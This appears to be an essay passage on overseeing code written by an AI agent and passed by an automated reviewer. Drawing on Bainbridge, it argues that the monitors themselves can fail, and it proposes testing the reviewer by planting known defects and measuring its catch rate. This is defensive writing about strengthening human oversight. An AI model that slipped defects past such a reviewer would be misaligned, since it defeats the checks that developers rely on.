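A person who reviews code that an AI agent has written and an automated reviewer has passed sees fewer defects than before, but those left are the hardest to spot. Bainbridge's objection to alarms also applies, because someone has to notice when the automated reviewer fails. If a third machine watches the reviewer, someone has to notice when that machine fails.

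The developer can still do useful work if she stops acting as the last check on every change. She can supply the facts that the machines lack, decide which actions they may take without her, and test the automated reviewer. To test it, she could plant 50 known defects in ordinary changes and count how many it catches. If it catches 45, its true detection rate for defects of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. Such testing suits human attention better than watching for rare failures, because she chooses when to do it and knows what she is looking for. But she has to invent realistic defects, including ones the machines' makers did not foresee, which requires understanding the program well enough to know how it could go wrong.
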